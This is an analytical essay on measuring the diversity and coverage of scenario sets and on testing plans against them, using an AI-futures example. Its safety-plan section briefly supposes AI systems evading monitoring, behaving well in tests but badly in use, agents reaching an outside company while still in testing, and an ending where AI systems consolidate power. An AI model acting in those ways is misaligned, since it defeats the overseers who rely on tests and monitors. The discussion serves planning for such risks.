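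Mean distances are also hard to compare between sets of different sizes. Two scenarios can differ on all four factors and score 4, but three can average at most 3.67, and four at most 3.17. The mean therefore tends to fall as a set grows, even if every added scenario is useful. Dividing the mean by the highest possible mean for that number of scenarios gives a fairer comparison. The example set then scores 2.17/3.17, or 68%, and the three-scenario set scores 100%.

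### Selecting scenarios by distance

Analysts can also use distance to choose a set of scenarios. They usually start with the combinations that passed the consistency check and have a program find the few that are furthest apart. Tietje published a method of this kind in *Identification of a small reliable and efficient set of consistent scenarios* (2005), with a distance measure for whole sets and a small selection algorithm. Tietje tested three approaches on a large case study from ETH, the Swiss university, and compared the scenarios they selected to show that the approaches support one another. This agreement suggests that the choice of algorithm matters little, but it is not evidence that planners need these scenarios more than others.

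Carlsen and colleagues call their version Scenario Diversity Analysis. The analyst supplies the factors and levels, and the method generates the sets whose scenarios differ most from one another. This works against conservatism, because scenarios that all stay close to business as usual can't be far apart. The researchers think planners can combine the method with the distinct storylines of a good workshop, so that the computer picks the combinations of levels and people decide what connects them. In *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (2016), Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues also take into account where a policy would fail.

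A method that maximises the distance between scenarios depends on how people define the factors. In *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques*, Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort (2015) therefore look for a set that is diverse even if the factors and levels are somewhat uncertain and the people involved disagree about what counts as a diverse combination. They turned the method into software, which the international agricultural research partnership CGIAR and its partners used for scenarios about food security, livelihoods and regional environmental change.

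The AI example shows how a distance method can leave out a level of a factor. Every pair of the combinations A1 B1 C1 D1, A2 B2 C2 D1 and A3 B3 C3 D1 differs on three factors, so the minimum distance is three. No set of three scenarios can have a larger minimum, because D has only two levels and at least two of the scenarios must share one. A program that maximises the minimum distance could therefore choose this set, even though it has no future in which many organisations have the strongest systems.

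Maximizing the differences between scenarios can also leave out a factor's middle levels. Suppose a program scores the pace of progress as 1 for "stalls", 2 for "continues" and 3 for "accelerates", then adds up the differences between every pair in a set of four scenarios. Two scenarios at 1 and two at 3 give a total of 8, but if one scenario is at 2, the total is at most 7. Maximizing the total therefore favors sets in which progress stalls or accelerates but never continues, which would be a strange result for a company that expects it to continue.

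Companies also use simpler figures to choose among candidate scenarios. Graessler and Oezcan developed the three measures in *Quality Key Figures for Developing Future Scenarios* to leave less room for interpretation when a team picks its scenarios. Teams typically pick three, including a positive and a negative extreme. Graessler and Oezcan tried the measures at an international mechanical engineering company, in eight workshops and three rounds with its managing directors, and the company used the resulting scenarios in its strategy. This suggests that managers will work with such figures. Testing whether the figures improve the choice would require comparing the set with one that a similar team picked without them.

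### The smallest set that covers every level

Seeve and Vilkkumaa instead require every level to occur at least once. They build on Jenkins (1997), who looked for the smallest number of combinations that together include all levels. Mathematicians call this a set cover problem. Its weakness is that many sets of the same size may include every level, and some contain rather inconsistent combinations.

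They therefore add a rule for choosing among these sets. Their program first finds the smallest possible number of combinations, which can't be lower than the number of levels of the largest factor. Among the sets of that size, it selects the one whose least consistent combination scores highest. If two sets tie, it compares their second-lowest scores, and so on.

In one example, the factors are the electricity company's competitors, customer loss and technology. The competitors factor has four levels, so a set needs at least four combinations to cover them all. The program finds four combinations that cover all ten levels across the three factors, each with a consistency of 2.33. Another set also covers all ten levels, with scores of 2.00, 2.00, 2.67 and 3.00. Its mean is higher, at 2.42, but the program rejects it because its lowest score is 2.00.

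To turn this preference into something a computer can minimise, Seeve and Vilkkumaa give each combination a weight:

w = K + K^(1 − q)

Each combination has a weight of K + K^(1−q), where K is the smallest possible number of combinations, here 4, and q is the rank of the combination's consistency score, counted from the lowest score among the candidates. The program chooses the set with the smallest total weight. The first term adds K to the total for every combination in the set. The second term adds more for lower scores, with one combination at a given rank adding as much as K combinations one rank higher. If the lowest candidate score is 2.00, the combinations at 2.33 have rank 2 and weigh 4.25 each, so the chosen set weighs 4 × 4.25 = 17. The rival set weighs 5 + 5 + 4.06 + 4.02, or about 18.08.

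Preferring a high minimum makes sense because readers see every scenario, and one weak story may make the others less credible. But the ratings are sometimes too coarse to support this preference. With three factors, each score is the mean of three ratings, so scores of 2.33 and 2.00 come from sums of 7 and 6. That is a difference of one point on one pair, and two raters could easily disagree by that much. The two sets are also equally diverse. Both cover all ten levels and twelve pairs, with a lowest distance of 2 and a mean of 2.67 out of 3. If the company found the rival set's stories more useful, it would have good reason to choose them.

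The method is practical for large cases because it does not have to search every combination. Seeve and Vilkkumaa first look for a solution among a small number of the most consistent combinations. Adding further, less consistent candidates does not change the answer. In the three-factor example, the program picks the same four combinations from the best six as from the best 13.

Covering every level can also produce large distances, even when distance is not a criterion. The electricity company's six factors have 21 levels in total, and the program covers them with four combinations, the least consistent of which scores 1.33. Any two of these combinations share at most one level, so the lowest distance is 5. The mean distance is 5.5 out of 6, the highest possible for any four combinations. This result depends on the factors having three or four levels each. In the AI example, a set of four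 could cover both levels of D by using D2 only once, which would bring its mean distance slightly below the maximum.

A level that appears in only one scenario is seen in only one combination with other levels. In the three-scenario AI set, international limits occur only together with reliable control and a few leading firms. A ministry that tests a treaty proposal on this set would learn nothing about how the treaty works when control fails. It would need another scenario with C3, even though the set already scores 11 of 11 on the levels measure.

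Clients do not always want the smallest set. In the project for Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization, the team had an optimal set of four scenarios, but the organisation wanted five, some of which had to include levels that were rare or missing among the most consistent combinations. The team therefore picked the final set by hand, using an interactive map of the 10,000 most consistent combinations. This seems a sensible use of the mathematics, since the team could still check what each choice added and left out.

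### What the measures show about published sets

Using Scenario Diversity Analysis, Carlsen and colleagues found in 2016 that the IPCC's older emissions storylines were not maximally diverse. The IPCC's writers had based the storylines on the four combinations of two uncertainties. On those two factors alone, the mean distance between the storylines is 8/6, or 1.33, the highest possible for four scenarios, so the shortfall must come from the other matters they describe. Such shortfalls are common in two-factor sets because the writers choose the two main contrasts carefully and then fill in the rest by intuition.

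*Diversity in global environmental scenario sets* (Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues, 2024) later applied the same method to six major sets that researchers and policymakers use to study global environmental change. It found relatively good diversity overall, a more favourable result than the earlier study's. The two findings are compatible, since a set can fall short of the maximum and still be fairly diverse. Carlsen helped to develop the method, so an assessment by an outside group would be useful, though the favourable result makes it unlikely that the researchers were looking for faults.

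Carlsen and colleagues also report a trade-off between covering more of the possible futures and adding redundancy, and connect it with the number of scenarios and with classic ways of building a scenario set. The two-factor grid shows this trade-off. Two scenarios from opposite corners already cover all four levels. Adding the other two corners covers the remaining pairs of levels, but each new scenario shares a level with both of the old ones, so the smallest distance between any two scenarios drops from 2 to 1.

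The acceptable amount of redundancy depends on how the scenarios will be used. For testing a plan, repeated levels are often worth having, because a fourth scenario may show the plan failing under a pairing that the other three don't contain. For a public debate, each additional scenario takes time and attention, so it should introduce something people have not yet considered. Before writing the scenarios, a team can list the new levels and pairs that each candidate would add. If a candidate adds no new level and only one or two new pairs, somebody should be able to explain why those pairs matter.

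### How the numbers mislead

All three measures depend on the list of factors and levels, and whoever draws up the list can improve the result without touching a scenario. Suppose the writer of the AI example deletes the three levels that no scenario uses. Factor D then has only one level left and drops out. The same four scenarios now look much better:

| Measure | Original list | Shortened list |
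|---|---|---|
| Levels covered | 8 of 11 (73%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| Pairs covered | 19 of 45 (42%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| Mean distance | 2.17 of 4 (54%) | 2.17 of 3 (72%) |

This isn't necessarily dishonest. A writer who tidies the factor list after choosing the scenarios will naturally remove factors that none of the scenarios used. The judge should therefore ask for the list as it was before the selection, and require a reason for every later deletion.

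Splitting a factor has a similar effect. If the writer splits the pace of progress into the pace of research and the pace of adoption, and the two move together in every scenario, each difference in pace counts twice. The mean distance of the example set rises from 2.17 to 2.83 (now out of 5), although the stories are the same. Factors that nearly always move together should count as one, unless some scenario in the set separates them.

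The distance measure also treats all differences as equal. Steady and Best are 2 apart, and so are Best and Worst. But control is reliable in both Steady and Best, while in Worst it fails at scale, and that difference would matter most to most users. If a user counts a difference in control three times, Steady and Best are still 2 apart, while every other distance rises to 4 or 5. Steady and Best are then the most similar pair, whereas without the weighting they tie with four other pairs.

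People can adjust weights until their favourite set scores best, so it is safer to fix the weights before the scenarios exist and to report the unweighted distances as well. Some methods set weights automatically. For the distance in their map, Seeve and Vilkkumaa divide each difference by the share of consistent combinations that contain the level. A level that occurs in 10% of the combinations therefore counts five times as much as one that occurs in half of them. This helps users find combinations with rare levels, which they need for full coverage. But a rare level may make little difference to the plan, so this weighting does not replace asking users what matters to them.

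Maps of scenarios also need care, because two dimensions cannot show all the differences between combinations of ten factors. The electricity company's map preserves about 36% of the variation among the 100 most consistent combinations, and the emergency supply project's map about 31%. Most of the difference between two of the five chosen scenarios does not show on the second map. Dots that are close together may therefore represent quite different futures. The software addresses this by showing a dot's factor levels when the user clicks on it, and a printed report can list them in a table.

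None of the measures can detect a factor that nobody listed, and this is their most serious limitation. The AI example has no factor for war, the economy or the supply of electricity to data centres. If all four writers assume ten years of peace and growth, a set could score 100% on every measure and still leave a company unprepared for a recession.

A recent attempt to generate every scenario automatically has the same limit. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that needs a list of actors, possible events and drivers, the factors that distinguish one future from another. The program searches all permitted chains of events up to a fixed length and returns one scenario for each different outcome on the drivers. It doesn't rank the scenarios by likelihood, so it doesn't favor familiar futures.

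In one test, the program started from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, and if each pair is either at war or at peace, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible outcomes. Chains of up to five events reached only eight scenarios, which put five of the pairs at war. These included all three wars that broke out among the six countries by the start of 2026. However, the researchers published the model years after the starting date and could have had the later wars in mind when they decided which events to allow, which makes the result less impressive.

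In a test on shipping routes, the set for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea from December 2023, but not the production stops of January 2024. So a set may contain every outcome its model can reach within the limit and still miss something a manufacturer would want to know.

The best protection is to have other people draw up the list. *Advancing a toolkit of diverse futures approaches for global environmental assessments* lists including diverse actors, perspectives and contexts as one of four challenges for such studies. For the AI example, the judge could ask an electricity grid planner, a trade union official and a hospital manager to each write down five uncertainties before seeing the scenarios. If two of them name the same missing factor, the judge adds it, works out its level in each scenario and counts again.

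The judge can also compare the scenarios and list everything that stays the same in all of them. In the example set, the first item would be that a few firms have the strongest systems. The writers would then have to say whether they are sure of each item or never thought about it.

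## Covering the outcomes that would make a plan fail

A plan can fail in the same way in scenarios that differ on every factor. Suppose the imaginary Finnish electricity company wants to build a wind farm. In one of its scenarios a recession cuts demand, and in another the neighbouring countries flood the market with solar power. Electricity is cheap in both scenarios, so the wind farm loses money in both. Measures of how far scenarios differ usually compare their assumptions, so this pair would score as diverse.

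### Different causes, similar outcomes

In *The diversity of socio-economic pathways and CO2 emissions scenarios*, Guivarch, Rozenberg and Schweizer (2016) used a computer model of the world economy and its energy use. They sorted the uncertain inputs into seven groups with two or three alternatives each, which gives 432 combinations, and ran the model once for each, without any climate policy. In 15% of the runs, total emissions up to 2100 passed the threshold for "high". Most of these high-emission runs fit one of four combinations of conditions, all of which include plentiful fossil fuels and energy-intensive habits.

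| Productivity growth | Further condition | Growth in world income per head |
|---|---|---|
| Fast in the US, and other countries catch up fast | none | High |
| Fast in the US, but other countries catch up more slowly | none | Fairly high |
| Medium in the US | Few low-carbon technologies | Fairly low |
| Medium in the US | Low energy efficiency | Fairly low |

A writer who associates high emissions with rapid growth would miss the last two. They matter because climate measures may be harder to afford in a poorer world with high emissions, as Guivarch and colleagues note. So two scenarios can have the same outcome for one plan and different outcomes for another.

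Similar assumptions can also lead to different outcomes. Guivarch and colleagues looked for the causes of a future with high emissions and relatively high incomes in poor countries. Their best combination had five conditions, including fast growth in the US and plentiful fossil fuels, but a third of the runs that met all five had a different outcome. In some of those runs, emissions were high but the poor countries stayed poorer. In this model, heavy energy use can raise energy prices enough to slow growth. Runs that met all five conditions still differed in energy efficiency and low-carbon technologies, so a story that left these out would give no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

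### Scenario discovery

Scenario discovery starts from a plan's failures and works back to their causes. Researchers at RAND developed it in the early 2000s, according to *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026). Bryant and Lempert described a version in *Thinking inside the box* (2010). Lempert (2020) argues that experts who pick scenarios by judgement may not find the best small set for a decision, and that scenarios should be outputs of the analysis rather than inputs to it.

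The analyst runs a simulation model many times with different assumptions, decides what counts as failure, and marks the runs in which the plan fails. An algorithm then looks for a simple rule that picks out these runs. The most common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), starts with all the runs and repeatedly cuts off a thin slice, such as those with the highest electricity prices. Each time, it cuts the slice whose removal most improves the rule, usually by raising the share of failures among the remaining runs. Finally, it tests whether putting any slices back would improve the rule.

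Two measures describe how good a rule is:

coverage = failures the rule selects / all failures

density = failures the rule selects / all runs the rule selects

"Coverage" here means the share of failures that a rule selects, a narrower meaning than the range of futures in a set. Suppose the electricity company runs its model 1,000 times and the wind farm loses money in 200 runs. The rule "low prices and heavy customer loss" selects 150 runs. The plan fails in 120 of these and works in the other 30. The rule's coverage is 120/200 = 60%, so it misses 80 failures. Its density, the share of selected runs that are failures, is 120/150 = 80%.

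The analyst can usually raise coverage only by lowering density, and vice versa. If the company drops the condition about customers, the rule might select 300 runs, of which 165 fail. Coverage would rise to 82.5%, but density would fall to 55%. Guivarch and colleagues faced a similar choice when they looked for the causes of low emissions combined with low incomes in poor countries. One rule had 100% density and 31% coverage, while another had 72% density and 96% coverage. They chose the narrow rule because they wanted to find several different causes. The wide rule would be better for testing a plan with a single scenario, since overlooking a failure usually does more harm than examining a harmless future.

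A rule also has to be simple enough to turn into a story. Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, measures this by the number of uncertain inputs that the rule restricts. In EMA Workbench's software tutorial, *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, the first rule selects 45 of 882 runs, and all 45 are of interest. But it captures only about half of the 89 runs of interest, and it has six conditions, more than most readers would remember. Ter Horst and colleagues cite advice to use no more than three or four rules, each with two or three uncertainties. Rules this simple may leave some users unsatisfied, because Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, found in experiments that users preferred greater accuracy.

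The analyst can search again for the failures that the first rule missed. Guivarch and colleagues left the runs that earlier rules had captured in the data but marked them as no longer of interest, which pushed the program towards a different cause. They stopped when no new rule had a density above 50%.

A reviewer can use the rules as a checklist for a finished set. If none of the electricity company's scenarios combines low prices with heavy customer loss, the set leaves out the conditions behind 60% of the failures in the model. That figure is a share of the failing runs, not of all the failures that could happen, so it depends on which assumptions the analyst tried. Testing more low prices would produce more failures without making low prices any more likely. The model may also omit a cause of failure. Guivarch and colleagues found only one combination that led to high emissions with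 higher incomes in poor countries, and they attribute this to the structure of their model.

### Choosing failures that differ

Scenarios chosen only because the plan fails in them may show the same failure several times. In *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios* (2016), Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues therefore selected scenarios for diversity as well as for failure of the plan. They applied the method to climate-resilient infrastructure in the Volta, Orange and Zambezi river basins, and introduced the criteria one at a time to see how each affected the choice of scenarios.

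Dams show why both criteria are useful, because a plan can do badly in a dry future and miss an opportunity in a wet one. Cervigni reports in *Enhancing the Climate Resilience of Africa's Infrastructure* that Africa could lose hydropower worth $83 billion in the driest future. The wettest could bring gains of $53 billion, but only if engineers change the designs to use the extra water.

Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, explain how Carlsen and colleagues measure the diversity D of a set:

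D = w × mean distance + (1 − w) × smallest distance

Here w is a weight between 0 and 1. Including the smallest distance penalizes sets that contain nearly identical scenarios. In their application, Eker and Kwakkel first keep the scenarios with bad outcomes, then choose the most diverse set among them. They measure distance between outcomes, so two scenarios with the same loss but different causes do not count as diverse.

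An invented example shows how each criterion can change which scenarios a planner chooses. The planner wants to select two of four futures for a dam, and the plan fails if either loss reaches 8 out of 10.

| Future | Loss of electricity | Loss of water for farms |
|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 5 |
| Q | 9 | 4 |
| R | 3 | 9 |
| S | 0 | 0 |

Choosing by total loss gives P and Q, which are nearly the same future. Choosing by distance alone gives P and S, but the plan works in S. Keeping only the failures and then taking the two furthest apart gives Q and R, so the planner sees one future where the main shortage is electricity and another where it is water for farms.

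Carlsen and colleagues conclude that combining the criteria can make selection systematic and transparent. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that planners who choose scenarios this way make better decisions. Eker and Kwakkel point out that different plans can fail under very different conditions, so scenarios chosen to test one plan may not test its rivals severely enough. If a planner is comparing three dam designs, the search should include scenarios in which each design fails.

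### When people treat a collection as a sample

Researchers sometimes collect every scenario they can find and report the median, which can mislead because the scenarios aren't a random sample. *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles of opportunity* (Beath, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines the database behind the IPCC's latest assessment, in which a few models and joint projects supplied many of the scenarios. A team that submits ten near-copies has ten times as much influence on the statistics as a team that submits one. The IPCC had already dealt with this problem in its 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, where it left 13 scenarios from one group out of its emission statistics because their emissions hardly varied.

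Beath and colleagues replace such case-by-case decisions with a weight for each scenario:

weight = relevance × quality / similarity to the other scenarios

They tried the part of the formula that corrects for similarity on 97 scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot. The median year in which greenhouse gas emissions reach net zero moved from 2098 to 2088. Only 50 of the 97 scenarios reach net zero this century, so the median falls among the last few to do so, where a small change in weights can probably move it a long way. Among those 50 alone, the median moved only from 2071 to 2068. Even so, a target of 2098 would have depended partly on which teams had submitted the most scenarios.

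Weighting reduces the effect of repetition but cannot reveal a gap, because a future that no team has modelled has no scenario to weight. Beath and colleagues also warn that giving unusual scenarios more weight may lend too much influence to those that are barely realistic. The same caution applies to AI futures. If 30 of 50 published scenarios ended with a government taking over the leading AI companies, this would not make the chance 60%, because the writers may have read one another's work.

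### Checking a plan's assumptions without a model

Nobody has a simulation model of AI, governments and companies that planners could trust to find the outcomes that would make a plan fail, but the judge can work backwards from the plan by hand. For each step, the judge writes down what has to be true for the step to work, describes an outcome in which it is false, and checks whether any scenario includes that outcome. A scenario counts only if it describes the outcome, not if it is merely compatible with it, because readers will not test the plan against an outcome the writer left out.

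In an invented safety plan, a leading AI company will keep training and selling more capable systems until a warning sign appears, such as a system evading monitoring in a test. The company then needs two weeks to confirm the sign and another six to take the system out of use. The table shows this plan checked against the example set, using the storyline added earlier for Worst, in which failed tests come four months before the first outage.

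| The plan assumes that | Outcome that breaks the assumption | In the example set? |
|---|---|---|
| A sign appears before serious harm | The first sign is the harm itself | No; in Worst the failed tests come first |
| The company recognises the sign | Systems behave well in tests and badly in use | No; in Worst the tests reveal the problem |
| At least eight weeks pass between sign and harm | Harm follows within days | No; in Worst there are about four months |
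| The company stops despite competition | Managers see the sign and carry on | Unclear; the writer has not decided |
| Stopping its own systems is enough | A competitor's system or a stolen one does the harm | Unclear; the writer has not decided whose systems fail |
| Repairs remove the danger | The sign disappears but the danger remains | Only if the firm in Worst repairs its systems before the outages |
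| False alarms are rare | Staff see so many signs that they stop reacting | No |

The first three rows show a serious gap. The whole plan depends on a warning, but the company could test it on all four scenarios without facing harm that comes unannounced. Worst, which looks like the hardest test, gives the company plenty of warning. In Best, a small accident in 2027 also comes early enough for governments to pass safety laws. Control is reliable in Steady, and Middle has no storyline yet.

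Adding the missing levels would not fix this, because "Control fails at scale" covers failures both with and without warning. A set could include all 11 levels and still leave out failures without warning. An easier solution is to use Middle, in which control is patchy. Its writer could describe a fault that no test looks for and that shuts down a whole region's hospitals one night. Like any other storyline, this one would need to be justified. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face offers some support, because the agents reached an outside company while OpenAI was still testing them, so the test gave no warning before the harm. But that attack did far less damage than a hospital shutdown would, and the writer would have to justify the difference in scale.

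The company can then change the plan, for example by adding measures that don't depend on a warning sign. It might sell each new system to a few low-risk customers first, and supply hospitals only if their staff can work without the system. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) describes scenario discovery as a way to let decision-makers hedge against unacceptable outcomes, and a check by hand can serve the same purpose.

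The check has no equivalent of coverage or density, so it gives no estimate of what share of possible failures the table contains or how often a broken assumption would lead to harm. Its results also depend on who lists the assumptions, so somebody who expects the plan to fail should write a separate list.

Checking assumptions one at a time can also miss failures that occur only when two assumptions are wrong. Suppose harm follows ten weeks after the sign instead of the four months in Worst. The company needs eight weeks, so the plan still works. If instead confirming the sign takes five weeks rather than two, the company needs eleven weeks, which is still within the four months in Worst. But if both happen, the company needs eleven weeks and has only ten, so the system is still in use when the harm occurs. The judge should also test pairs of assumptions, starting with those that affect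 the same deadline.

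## Using generic types of future to find missing scenarios

A list of factors, or of a plan's assumptions, contains only what somebody thought to write down. To look for scenarios that such a list misses, the judge can compare the set with archetypes, generic types of future that recur across many scenario studies. If the set has no scenario of one type, such as collapse, its writers may have had a good reason to leave it out, or they may never have considered it.

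### Dator's four types

Dator (2009), in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, explains the origin of the best-known scheme. Dator, a futures researcher at the University of Hawaii, had set out to predict the one true future, but kept finding statements about it that contradicted one another and still made sense on their own premises. He began to collect images of the future instead. They came from company and government plans, politicians' speeches, the last chapters of books, science fiction, opinion polls, and his students and audiences around the world. He sorted them into four piles:

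- Continuation, which Dator calls continued growth: the economy keeps growing, and people and institutions develop in ways that keep it growing. This is the official future of nearly every modern government.
- Collapse: society breaks down, whatever the cause, and either falls back to a simpler stage or dies out.
- Discipline: people decide that growth is harmful or cannot last, and organise life around values such as a religion or love of the land.
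- Transformation: technologies such as artificial intelligence and genetic engineering change life itself, including human beings.

Dator left out images of a future that never changes and the belief that the future is in God's hands. Some of the other images overlapped, but he found that most fit naturally into just one of the four piles. He doesn't say how many images he sorted or mention anyone else repeating the sorting, so the number four rests on one experienced reader's judgement. He also gives no evidence for his claim that all four types are equally probable in the long run. To look for gaps in a set of scenarios, a judge only needs to assume that each type could happen.

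Dator uses the types mainly in workshops, to make people question the assumption that the future will be like the present. In August 2006, more than 500 citizens spent 45 minutes in one of four rooms, each furnished as a different Hawaii in 2050, and then moved to a second room. Four very different futures suit this purpose, but they may not cover everything a company or ministry needs to test a plan.

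Later users have loosened the definitions. UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, lists the types as baseline, collapse, new equilibrium and transformation. *Leveraging Strategic Foresight to Advance Worker Safety, Health, and Well-Being* describes a new equilibrium as a future in which something challenges the current system, which has to change in some way to regain its balance. This is much wider than Dator's discipline, which requires people to change what they live for. A new law on AI testing could be enough for a new equilibrium.

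### Types drawn from scenarios, documents and films

The Global Scenario Group studied how society and the environment might develop together. According to *Scenario Archetypes* (Hunt, Lombardi and colleagues, 2012), two research institutes, Tellus and the Stockholm Environment Institute, assembled the group in 1995. In 1997 it proposed three families of future, and over the following years it defined two variants of each.

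| Family | Variants | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional Worlds | Market Forces; Policy Reform | The world changes gradually, led by markets or by a strong policy push for sustainability. |
| Great Transitions | New Sustainability Paradigm; Eco-Communalism | New values and new approaches to development emerge. |
| Barbarization | Fortress World; Breakdown | Societies fragment, institutions fail and the environment collapses. |

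Hunt and colleagues needed scenarios for testing UK urban regeneration projects over 40 years, and wanted to know whether they could reuse the group's scenarios. They found more than 450 scenarios published between 1997 and 2011, and read the narratives of more than 160 to sort them into the six variants. They conclude that the themes of published scenarios converge, and that four variants are distinct enough to use with stakeholders: Market Forces, Policy Reform, New Sustainability Paradigm and Fortress World.

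The number of scenarios makes the support for the six variants look stronger than it is. Hunt and colleagues fixed the categories before they started, so the sorting could show that many scenarios fit them but was unlikely to reveal a seventh category. The scenarios are also not independent. A dozen of the studies contain a scenario called World Markets, and at least one scenario is based directly on the Global Scenario Group's work. Some sorting decisions are hard to follow, such as the placement of a scenario called TechnoGarden under both Policy Reform and Fortress World.

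The results table has about thirty entries under Market Forces but only three under Breakdown, one of which is also under Fortress World. A judge who used only the four recommended variants would have no separate type for a complete breakdown, and might not notice that a set lacked such a scenario.

In *Extracting scenario archetypes*, Fergnani and Jackson (2019) used computer analysis of documents about the future to gather material for scenarios, with the future of work as their test case. They took Dator's four types as given, so they could not have found a new one. In *The six scenario archetypes framework*, Fergnani and Song (2020) started without fixed types. They examined 140 science fiction films set in the future using grounded theory, a procedure in which researchers develop their categories from the material itself. They found six types, including one they call Growth & Decay.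 This suggests that the number of types depends on the material and the method. However, films are an unusual sample of possible futures because those in which little goes wrong are hard to sell.

### Sorting the example set

Before sorting the scenarios, the judge has to decide what would continue, collapse or change. *Evolution of framework foresight part 5 archetypes*, a guide to the method, treats the topic as a system and defines a system loosely as "the way things are done". For the example set, the system could be the AI industry or the society that uses its products. The society is the better choice because the set's users want to test plans for living with AI.

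The rest of the procedure is short:

1. Assign each scenario to a type and write down the reason.
2. Have a second person do the same without seeing the first person's answers.
3. List the types that have no scenario, and those that have only a disputed one.
4. For each of these, write a scenario or a reason for the gap.

The second person should see the combinations without the names, because a scenario called Worst will almost certainly end up under collapse.

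| Scenario | Type | Reason | Possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Continuation | Present trends carry on, and governments adopt little that binds. | None obvious |
| Middle | Continuation | National rules exist, but they don't change the general direction. | New equilibrium, if the rules are a response to patchy control |
| Best | Transformation | Fast progress under reliable control would change most work and institutions. | Continuation, if the economy just grows faster |
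| Worst | Collapse | Control fails at scale, and governments do little about it. | Continuation, if services recover quickly |

None of the scenarios is a Discipline future. Middle might count as one under the wider definition, but nothing in it suggests that people want less AI or want it for different purposes. Sorting the scenarios into the Global Scenario Group's families gives a similar result if "safe AI" replaces "sustainability". Steady is Market Forces, Middle and Best are both Policy Reform, Worst is Breakdown, and no scenario fits either variant of Great Transitions.

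To fill the gap, the writer could describe a future in which voters want teaching, care and most office work to stay with people. Governments therefore limit the training of new systems, and progress stalls. Existing systems remain reliable, and a few firms still own the strongest ones. This is A1 B1 C2 D1 if each country acts alone, or A1 B1 C3 D1 if there is a treaty. The national version is easier to defend for 2030, because a treaty takes longer to agree than national laws take to pass. The team rejected a stall because investment and test scores were still rising, but that reason doesn't apply to a stall that governments impose.

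This scenario includes a stall partly by luck. The writer could instead have written a discipline scenario in which progress continues under strict limits, leaving the set without a stall. Sorting by type also doesn't show that the set lacks a future in which many organisations have the strongest systems, because that could happen in any of the four types. The count of missing levels had already revealed both gaps.

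Counting levels can also miss gaps. The three-scenario set that covers all 11 levels has no transformation scenario, because control fails at scale in its only scenario with accelerating progress. Both checks are quick, so it is practical to do both.

### The Centre for Future Generations' set

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has published a set of AI futures that is useful for trying out the types. Its team began with 25 uncertainties and kept nine, such as whether AI systems can speed up AI research at least threefold. Each could be true or false, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten clusters, and then revised them with the help of outside experts.

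The five resulting scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) have alternative endings. The table groups nine of the endings by Dator's types, with society as the system and "new equilibrium" used where only the wider definition fits.

| Scenario and ending | Type | Reason | Possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau: A Bright Winter | Continuation | AI becomes an ordinary tool, and people have time to adapt. | Collapse, if the system is the AI industry |
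| Plateau: Decentralised Mayhem | New equilibrium | After a wave of cyberattacks, governments ban open publication of large models. | Collapse, while the attacks last |
| Big AI: The Agent Economy | Continuation | The economy grows faster, with very uneven benefits. | Transformation, since AI does about 40% of cognitive work |
| Big AI: Silicon Blackmail | Continuation | Three companies become too important for governments to regulate. | Transformation, if the shift in power is large enough |
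| Diplomacy: Licensed Utopia | New equilibrium | A treaty limits AI development and requires companies to have licences. | Transformation, since the world economy grows by 7% a year |
| Diplomacy: Unstable Pause | New equilibrium | The US and China stop companies from releasing stronger systems. | Continuation, since development goes on in private |
| Arms Race: Hot War | Collapse | The US and China fight over Taiwan, with largely automated command. | Depends on how much survives the war |
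| Arms Race: Multipolar World | New equilibrium | Rival blocs settle into a fragile balance. | Continuation of the rivalry |
| Takeoff: Loss of Control | Collapse or transformation | AI systems try to consolidate their power. | The type itself is unclear |

At most one of the nine endings has a single obvious type, so two people could easily produce different lists. Earlier examples can help settle some cases. In an exercise on space travel, for instance, Dator classed a future as continued growth even though global corporations really ruled it and it had both enormous wealth and a huge underclass. Both endings of Big AI resemble that future, which supports placing them under continuation.

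An AI takeover is harder to place because Dator's collapse includes human extinction from any cause, while his transformation includes a world in which humans are one intelligence among many. His reading list suggests that he classifies such futures by what happens to people. He puts Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us* under collapse and Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* under transformation, although both are about powerful new technologies. By that standard, a takeover that kills or permanently disempowers people is a collapse, even if the AI systems flourish.

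The judge should count a takeover only once. If it counts as both collapse and transformation, a set may seem complete even though it has no transformation that people live through and no collapse with an ordinary cause, such as war or a financial crisis. To check for this, the judge can remove the takeover and see which types no longer have a scenario. In the Centre's set, Hot War would still represent collapse.

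The Plateau scenario shows why the choice of system matters. In A Bright Winter, AI shares crash and many start-ups fold, but daily life changes slowly. That is a collapse, or at least a slump, for the industry and continuation for everyone else. The Centre for Future Generations might object to the word "continuation", because its press release, *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, claims that significant transformation lies ahead in all the scenarios it examined. This is compatible with the table if "transformation" means large changes and not the replacement of one system by another. But a judge who went by the press release would find no continuation in the set.

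Discipline depends just as much on the definition. Four endings count if it means a new equilibrium, but none clearly fits Dator's sense. In Licensed Utopia, AI is restricted for safety, and countries then raise the limits to get more out of the technology. The closest match is a movement of "AI-refusers" in the Diplomacy scenario, whose way of life attracts millions of people but remains a side issue. So the Centre's set and the example set may both lack a future in which a whole society chooses to use less AI because of its values.

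The Centre's set includes the two futures that sorting the example set by type failed to find. Progress stalls in A Bright Winter, and capable systems spread widely in Decentralised Mayhem. But A Bright Winter is a continuation scenario, and the example set already had two of those, so a judge who was only filling empty types would have had no reason to add it.

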